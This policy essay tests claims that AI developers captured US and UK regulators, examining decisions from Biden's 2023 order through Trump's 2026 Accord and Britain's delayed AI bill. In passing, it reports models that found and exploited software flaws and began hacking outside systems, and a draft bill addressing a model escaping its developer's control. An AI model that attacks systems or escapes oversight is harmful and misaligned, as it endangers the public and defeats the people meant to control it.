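Companies can also use the language of safety to avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine tools that companies present as protecting the public, including encryption, bias tests and methods for aligning models with human aims. They argue that these tools are also a form of legal influence, because companies can use them to escape existing rules or redirect regulators' attention.

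Federated learning, one of their examples, trains a model on data that stays on people's own devices. If a privacy law applies to companies that "collect" personal data, a company using this technique could argue that it collects none, even though it profits from what the data contain. Similarly, a developer that runs its own safety tests could persuade officials that regulation should consist of those tests.

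The technique may still protect people's privacy, and the tests may still find real dangers. To show capture, a critic would need a case where officials accepted either tool instead of a rule that would have protected the public better.

### When companies disagree

Developers now argue in public about several of these questions. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban.

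Disagreement of this kind can protect officials, as Milgrom and Roberts's model predicts. For example, Sacks's attack led Amodei to explain publicly which companies SB 53 exempted and who had proposed the exemption.

But disagreement between rivals does not protect officials from absorbing a view the rivals share. Sacks and Amodei both say that America must stay ahead of China in AI. Sacks concludes that states should not regulate developers, and Amodei that the United States should stop selling China advanced chips. An official who listened only to these two would hear them debate how to stay ahead, but would hear almost no argument against the goal itself. Abiri's objection comes from a legal scholar, and objections about jobs or copyright usually come from unions and artists.

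An official may also mistake the middle of the industry's range of views for a neutral position. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a ban), one company wants 2 and another wants 4. An official who splits the difference would choose 3, regardless of whether the best policy for the public is 1 or 7.

Researchers who compare officials' views with the industry's should score each company separately. They should also separate the claims on which developers disagree from those on which nearly all of them agree, because only the shared claims are relevant to whether officials have absorbed an outlook common to the industry.

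### Who gains from the accusation

A company can use an accusation of capture to help defeat a rule without discussing what the rule does. Nearly everyone in the dispute over Anthropic had a financial interest or had recently had one. Sacks came from venture capital. Elon Musk, who endorsed one of Sacks's posts, runs a competing developer. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it.

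The accusation is also very hard to disprove. Critics can say that a company supports a rule to keep out competitors or opposes it to escape oversight. Either may be true, but if a critic treats both support and opposition as proof, the company has no way to show its innocence.

Amodei was writing about accidents in AI systems in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so it is less likely that he invented the danger to sell regulation. But a sincere founder can still favour rules that happen to suit the company.

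## Testing the charge against US decisions

A general accusation of capture is almost impossible to disprove, but anyone can test an accusation about a specific decision by comparing what developers asked for with what officials did. Since 2023, two presidents and several state governments have made enough decisions about frontier AI to make this comparison possible.

### What the public says it wants

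Opinion polls are one imperfect way to define the public interest. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A month later, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

The polls show that most people say they want more checks on AI developers, but show little about which checks. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want licences for new models, or only fewer data centres nearby. In research that Birhane and colleagues cite, 68% of about 2,000 respondents raised violations of privacy and civil rights, which laws about catastrophic risk barely address. A 2026 poll also cannot show what people wanted in 2023, and American voters have since elected a president who promised to regulate AI less.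 Still, a decision moves policy towards what most people say they want if it adds a check on developers, and away from it if it removes one.

### Promises and reporting rules in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They faced no penalties for breaking these promises. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements like this one "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the government to turn its existing practices into rules because this would cost it little and force competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial.

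Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president power over industry, to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reports had to include safety test results. So the companies' promises probably did influence which remedy officials chose.

But developers and investors wanted different things, and the order fully satisfied none of them. It created none of the licences that Sam Altman had asked for, because a president cannot set up that kind of licensing system without Congress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the order could burden open-source developers. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained about red tape. The order also covered discrimination, consumer fraud and workers' rights,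 which counts against the charge that extreme risk had crowded out everything else.

### The repeal in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules the previous September and never finished them. The revocation moved policy away from a binding check that the government had already announced.

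The cause is nearly as clear, since Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed him that month, partly because of his technology policy, but he had already held the position for half a year. The largest developers had not publicly demanded repeal. Investors may have strengthened Trump's commitment, but his campaign promise is enough to explain the decision.

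The belief that the United States should lead the world in AI survived the change of president. Six days before the repeal, Harris (2025) welcomed a different order, on data centres and power supplies. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, she called it "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI". Developers had promoted this belief, but so had diplomats and generals in both parties. Harris combined it with support for safety rules, so it does not automatically lead to deregulation.

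### The Action Plan and the companies' requests

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 can be compared more closely with what companies requested, because the White House had asked for written submissions and received more than 10,000. A coalition of labour, consumer and environmental groups, quoted by Birhane and colleagues, said the plan was "written by Big Tech interests". The plan matched the main companies' requests only in part.

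| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Faster building of data centres and power supplies | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Made this one of its three main themes |
| A federal law to override state AI rules | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Left it out, though Trump supported it in his launch speech |
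| Government testing for national security risks | Anthropic, and OpenAI on a voluntary basis | Gave CAISI, the government's testing centre, this job |
| Tighter limits on chip exports | Anthropic; Google wanted some limits relaxed | Called for stricter enforcement, and for more exports to allies |

Companies did not always get what they wanted even when they agreed, as with copyright. The plan also said that federal agencies should buy language models only from companies whose systems are free of "ideological bias", which no major developer had requested. The rule came from the administration's own politics and gave developers a new condition to meet.

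The plan also left out much of what developers say about the future. Anthropic predicted in its submission that systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. The Insurance Journal opinion article *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticized the plan for ignoring such systems. If officials had adopted Anthropic's view of AI's future, we would expect the plan to give this prediction more weight.

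The timing also favours ideology as the explanation. Trump ordered the plan three days after taking office and said then that its purpose was American dominance in AI. In February Vice President Vance gave a speech in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office that prepared the plan, later described the speech as an attempt to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Submissions were due in mid-March, so the companies were writing to officials who had already announced their direction. The companies could still influence the details, and probably did in the chapter on infrastructure.

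Another decision that month is harder to explain by ideology. In April 2025 the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed this in July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The government thus sided with Nvidia against many Republicans, and against Anthropic, who wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The best explanation other than capture is trade policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks with China about rare-earth minerals, and the government soon demanded 15% of the revenue from these sales. Huang's access may still have mattered, but he may have succeeded by offering Trump a deal he liked, without changing anyone's beliefs about China.

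### State laws and the order against them

Developers disagreed openly about state regulation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to limit it, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives had passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The companies seeking limits did not have enough influence in Congress to win this vote on one of their main requests.

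Trump then tried without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. Birhane and colleagues describe it as an order "banning state-level AI regulations", which is an overstatement because a president cannot repeal a state law. The order's effect depended on judges and on whether states gave in to the threat.

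This order is stronger evidence of industry influence than the repeal was. Republicans often defend the powers of states, and several Republican governors had opposed the ban in Congress. The Senate had rejected a similar policy five months earlier. David Sacks, who came from venture capital, helped lead the work on the order. But Trump himself had called for a single national standard, so the order served his stated aims even though it offended part of his party. Sacks also held these views before he took office. The evidence suggests that investors and some developers had allies in the White House, but not that they had changed anyone's mind there.

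Officials can also favour restraint without being captured. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies regularly cause wonder, then fear, then hasty laws that protect the largest firms. He adds that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop and that agencies find it hard to revise old rules. He prefers general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for injury. An official who accepted this argument would oppose special AI laws partly to prevent capture. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because courts usually act after the harm, and no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. It also supports fewer AI statutes in general, and does not explain why the federal government should stop states from passing their own.

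California and New York passed frontier AI laws anyway. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A group of academics he had appointed then recommended more transparency, and he signed SB 53 a year after the veto, although Anthropic was the only major developer that backed it. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, but most of the companies had wanted no law at all.

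New York's RAISE Act is more useful to a critic because its original and amended versions can be compared. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. In December, the week after Trump's order, she signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The agreed version dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and borrowed much of SB 53's wording.

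This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which organised firms weaken a rule. The industry worked for the change and mostly got it. Hochul also had respectable reasons for it, since companies can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones, and a law that matched California's might be easier to defend against the federal government. She also kept a requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours, much stricter than California's 15 days. If this was capture, it was weak, because New Yorkers still ended up with more protection than before.

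### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded to be allowed to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked some of the measures.

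The officials involved did not defer to Anthropic. They did not reject its product out of caution either, since they wanted to use the models more freely than the company allowed. By the public-interest benchmark, the government was removing a check that a developer was defending. Capture theory usually describes industry putting pressure on the state, but in this case the state put pressure on a company.

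The dispute is strong evidence against capture by Anthropic but only weak evidence against capture by developers in general, because a government can punish one developer and still be too trusting of its rivals. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's defeat.

### After the models learned to hack

The clearest reversal began a few weeks later, in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. The year before, Lutnick had called national security a pretext for regulation, but in May his department signed its new testing agreements. The early-access order and the temporary ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models followed.

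Officials who had dismissed the warnings changed policy when they saw stronger evidence, even though the warnings came largely from a company they were fighting in court. They probably would not have done so if they had firmly believed that safety rules are a pretext. The change is also hard to reconcile with the charge that they had absorbed the industry's dislike of regulation. Anthropic lost sales because of the ban on foreign users, so the company is unlikely to have wanted it.

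Sacks had also left the White House in March, before Anthropic announced the model. In May Trump discussed AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador 2026) lists biological, nuclear and cyber risks among the subjects. The article comes from a think tank friendly to the administration and praises the talks as an achievement, so by then a loyal supporter could favour guardrails without seeming to side with Trump's opponents.

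A critic who thinks developers have made governments preoccupied with extreme risk could still cite this episode as evidence, because the new policy concentrated on the dangers developers talk about most and left the testing largely voluntary. But government testers in Britain had observed the cyber danger themselves, so officials did not have to rely on the companies' claims.

### An accord that Zuckerberg drafted

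On 29 September 2026 Trump agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

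Most of the text seems to have come from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea began with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives the sequence:

1. At a state dinner for Xi the week before, Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the two talked about AI.
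2. Zuckerberg discussed possible principles with Huang.
3. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang gathered support for it.
4. The executives agreed the text at a White House lunch, and Trump signed it the same day.

Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed Zuckerberg's role to Politico, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch.

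Critics of capture can rarely show so directly that a company's action produced a policy. They would still have to show that the policy turned away from the public interest, and that depends on what it is compared with. No federal law required these companies to hire an outside auditor, so the Accord adds a check compared with doing nothing, but it is feeble compared with a binding law because it has no penalties and originally had no timetable. According to Basu, it makes self-regulation the official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

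Even the signatories and their allies disagreed about what the Accord was for. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, treated the work as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. If officials later cite the Accord as a reason not to pass a law, it will look much more like corrosive capture than it does now.

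None of this required Trump to change his beliefs. On the same day, he repeated his longstanding promise not to "stifle" the technology. Biden, who was much more willing to regulate, had also begun with voluntary commitments, so presidents of both parties may simply find them quicker than legislation. The Accord is good evidence that executives can write policy for an official who already agrees with them.

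### Deadlines for December and January

On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with its Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

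Officials thus added deadlines to a text that had none, which is some evidence that they did more than pass on Zuckerberg's draft. But the pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Each company also hires its own auditor, as banks hired the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities before 2008.

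The task force's membership does not fit any simple account of capture. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Another, Emil Michael, is a former Uber executive, but he also led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Two and a half weeks after the Accord, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department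 and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next year. The expected number of deaths is 200, four times the figure in the bill, but a judge might well refuse to call a 2% chance imminent. The government would have to persuade a court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

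Safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, were among the angriest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

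Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices that already worked on the subject, and the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it, and that a weak first offer becomes the starting point for negotiation.

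The draft shows how capture could happen, but it cannot show that anyone captured Congress, because Congress has not adopted it. If Cimino is right, legislators asked a developer to write the legal text for its own regulation, presumably because it had the expertise and the lawyers. They could have adopted the word "imminent" without noticing what it would do. This time, outsiders objected within days, but only because someone had leaked the draft.

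The episode also weakens Sacks's claim that Anthropic uses safety rules to hold back smaller competitors, because this draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic itself. The company still wanted a federal law with outside evaluation, which is more than most of its competitors had supported in California. Its business interests and its concern about safety could both have shaped the draft.

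### The decisions compared

| Decision | Effect on checks | Best rival explanation | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Added, without penalties | Quicker than legislation | Weak |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Added, partly binding | Concern about new models | Mostly against |
| Repeal, January 2025 | Removed | Campaign promise | Weak |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mixed | Aims announced before companies wrote in | Weak, stronger on details |
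| H20 chip sales, July 2025 | Removed | Trade talks with China | Moderate, for Nvidia |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Added | Expert advice and a determined legislator | Against |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Threatened to remove | Trump's wish for one national standard | Moderate |
| Changes to the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Weakened a new check | Consistency with California | Moderate |
| Action against Anthropic, February 2026 | Tried to remove the company's own limits | Military control | Against |
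| Testing agreements and early access, 2026 | Added, mostly voluntary | Evidence of cyber abilities | Against |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Added, without penalties | Trump's dislike of regulation | Strong on industry's role, unproven on harm |

In each of the moderate cases, a company or investor seems to have influenced what an official did, but little suggests that the official came to see the world differently. Money and political pressure are therefore the obvious things to examine next.

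### Money, pressure and belief

Political spending can change a decision without persuading anyone. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who then avoids the subject may privately think regulation is a good idea.

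The amounts have grown since then. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It soon said it would oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides, but it gives much more to the side that wants fewer rules.

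Birhane and colleagues write that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's campaign, but these gifts went to his inauguration fund after the election, and Apple's came from its chief executive, Tim Cook. They came too late to have caused a promise Trump made in 2023. Elon Musk's $250 million for pro-Trump groups did come before the election, but Musk had supported SB 1047. If Musk had been paying for AI policy, Trump should have become more willing to regulate.

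Lobbying is harder to assess, because some of it is real persuasion. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the industry lobbies far more than everyone else, and that trade associations generally oppose any rules for general-purpose AI. Companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Another expert thought the appearance of industry consensus was the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to industry when it seems to agree. A trade association can create that appearance even when its members disagree, and officials who are convinced by it misunderstand the industry's views, whether or not any money is involved.

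Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that the legislators' own staff have no time for. Anthropic's bill fits this description, at least in Cimino's account, and so does Zuckerberg's Accord. This help makes some policies easier for officials to pursue than others, because a legislator who wanted a stricter bill would have to find someone else to write it.

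Researchers could separate the influence of money from that of belief by studying legislators who have announced their retirement, since they no longer need campaign money and have little reason to fear a hostile campaign. If these legislators become more willing to regulate developers, pressure was probably holding them back. If they keep their old positions, they are more likely to believe in them, although some will be hoping for a job in the industry.

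The companies do not act as if officials of both parties had come to think like them. Three days after the Accord, Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. They apparently thought their influence depended a good deal on who won elections.

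## Testing the charge against UK decisions

British officials have dealt with the same developers as American officials over the same years. Britain has less power over those companies because most of them are American, and even Google DeepMind, based in London, belongs to an American group. But a British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants, so gridlock is a weak explanation when a promised AI law does not appear.

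Surveys again offer a rough benchmark for the public interest. Birhane and colleagues cite one in which 72% of British respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. This doesn't show what kind of regulation they wanted, but it makes adding a check on developers easier to defend than promising one and dropping it.

### From the white paper to Bletchley

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on its "pro-innovation approach" to AI. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and developers would face no new law. Seven months later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI. Most of the government's steps in the table come from a timeline in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

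| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 29 March | The government publishes the white paper and announces a taskforce to build British AI capability |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million, partly to encourage the use of safe models |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says he has left Google and warns about AI |
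| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Scientists and executives publish the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes head of the taskforce |
| 7 July | The government disbands its AI Council |
| 7 September | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a focus on risk |
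| 9 September | The government disbands the advisory board of its data ethics centre |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The UK government's priorities seem to have shifted between 24 April, when the taskforce's money was still largely for building and adopting AI, and 7 June. Hinton's warning, the meeting with the executives and the extinction statement all happened in those six weeks, so their timing doesn't distinguish the companies' influence from the scientists'.

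The joint statement from the May meeting, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The executives discussed extreme risk with the prime minister when they could have influenced him, but a joint statement cannot show who raised the subject. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, who runs Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed growth in the industry and Britain's ambition to be a science superpower.

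Sunak could also have taken his view from the scientists. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking about the extinction statement when Sunak announced the summit. The statement's signatories included many university researchers with no AI product to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio.

The case against Hogarth is weaker than it first appears. He had invested heavily in AI companies, and the government said he would sell his holdings in businesses that built foundation models or safety tools for them. But he took the job 11 days after Sunak announced the summit, and the Lords committee that questioned him found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy. Another adviser, the start-up investor Matt Clifford, helped to prepare the summit and later wrote the next government's plan for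 AI-led growth, so his influence did not consistently favour one view of AI.

The government's loss of its previous advisers is more worrying. The AI Council and the ethics board had advised on many questions, including how businesses adopt AI, while their replacements mostly specialised in AI research and national security. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI Council, told the committee that ministers had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, replied that the rhetoric had changed but the work had stayed balanced. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said he had disbanded the two bodies for the sake of agility. Both closures came after the summit announcement, so they did not start the new outlook, though they may have entrenched it.

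By October Sunak was trying to spread this outlook. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) report in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted other governments to agree that AI could do "catastrophic harm". The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit used very similar words. China also signed, and American developers are very unlikely to have captured its government, but signing a declaration commits a government to very little.

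The turn towards extreme risk changed ministers' concerns much more than developers' obligations. Companies agreed to let governments test their models, but no law required it. This is consistent with the theory that developers like talk of extreme risk as long as the response is voluntary. If this was capture, it was weak, because the turn also left Britain with a testing institute and a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade, which it would not have had under the white paper alone.

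### What the Lords committee feared

The committee published its report in February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses, and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It thought officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to rely on a narrow pool of experts from companies. It also warned of groupthink, in which one view becomes dominant and nobody systematically challenges it. Its main proposals were practical:

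- measure how each new policy or standard would affect competition
- appoint people to argue against policies before ministers adopt them, and invite outside critics
- train officials in the technology
- publish proposed technical standards for consultation
- explain how senior recruits from industry will deal with conflicts of interest, and confirm within six months that they have done so

It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to take advice from ethicists and social scientists as well as security experts.

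The committee warned of a danger but did not identify any decision that industry had captured. It also wrote of "inadvertent regulatory capture", which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture because nobody intends it. Some of its witnesses had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz, which warned of a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses, invests in companies that might have to compete with such a cartel.

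The committee's own advice also reflected some industry views. It called worries about existential risk exaggerated and urged ministers to pay more attention to commercial opportunity. It cited evidence from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, among others, to argue that Britain should support innovation. It would be unfair to accuse the committee of absorbing the industry's dislike of regulation on these grounds, because it also called relying on voluntary commitments "naïve" and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

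### The government's answer

In April, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, responded to the warning about capture by explaining that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest (Donelan, 2024). Such declarations can reveal a shareholding but not a shared outlook, which was half of the committee's concern.

Donelan's covering letter is more revealing. She wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed the government's approach, and cited Microsoft's decision to open an AI hub in London as further evidence of its success. Most people would worry if a regulator cited banks' approval as proof of good banking policy. But Donelan also cited praise from safety experts, and ministers of every party boast when a large company invests in Britain.

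The committee's chair, Tina Stowell (2024), wrote on 2 May that she was disappointed, that safeguards had to go beyond declaring interests, and that even an unfounded impression of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. Two weeks later Donelan answered that the government had reduced its reliance on outside experts by hiring its own, many of them from leading AI companies, "without compromising our impartiality". Hiring reduces information dependence, but it does less to reduce groupthink if the recruits come from the same few companies as the outside experts.

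Donelan never committed to the committee's main safeguards. Six days after her second letter, Sunak called a general election, which Labour won. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) shows that the House of Lords did not debate the report until 21 November, more than nine months after its publication. Governments ignore many committee reports, so ignoring a warning about capture is not evidence of capture, but it left ministers with less to cite in their defence when critics later made the accusation.

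### A bill that never arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This was only a partial break with the Conservatives, because Donelan had accepted in April that targeted binding requirements might be needed, though she refused to rush. In November 2024 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within a year and turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

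In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. That summer Kyle talked about a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament. By October 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and there was still no bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

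At the start of December the government said it would seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, and would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue that agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to frontier models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

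The bill that Labour announced but failed to introduce is the best British candidate for a case of capture. It would have placed a check on developers, and the public appears to want more regulation. Evidence from tests of frontier models meanwhile strengthened the case for a law, so an honest minister who followed that evidence should have become keener on the bill after 2024.

The link to the developers' own actions is weak. A company does not have to lobby if ministers are already afraid of losing its product. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. But when developers kept models from British testers in September 2026, an American official said they were following US policy. Reynolds described the race as largely a contest between the United States and China. His fear can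 produce the result the companies might want even if he has not adopted their view of AI and they have not asked him for anything.

He may also exaggerate the danger. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, yet the difference is only four releases in a hundred. But these figures cover releases to customers, and Britain's early access for testing may be easier to lose. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) notes that UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Constantin, officials also fear that the institute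 could lose this access if Britain creates a new regulator. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees with Reynolds and argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### Powers in a cybersecurity bill

While Narayan was playing down the need for an AI bill, the government was seeking some of the same powers through a clause it added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in mid-October 2026. Smith explains that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and punish those that refused. A developer could fall within the law if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government left Parliament hardly any time to examine such wide powers.

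Ministers would not have asked for this clause if they had come to believe that regulating AI companies does more harm than good. The clause also fits the evidence better than a general suspicion of industry would, since UK AISI's tests had shown how well frontier models can attack networks. Its value will depend on whether the bill, which had not yet passed on 30 November, becomes law and whether ministers are willing to use the clause.

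That day Burnham also warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with UK AISI and the leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had both been at Sunak's meeting in 2023. Like Sunak, Burnham had talked to developers, warned of an extreme risk and called for international action. But Burnham now had a public institute to consult as well, and he asked it to publish its briefing letter to him. Outsiders could then judge the advice, which they could not do with Sunak's conversations.

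He proposed that independent experts be able to check how developers manage these risks. Six days later Reynolds ruled out making such checks compulsory before release.

### From Safety to Security

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Lords committee had wanted nearly the opposite when it asked for ethicists and social scientists.

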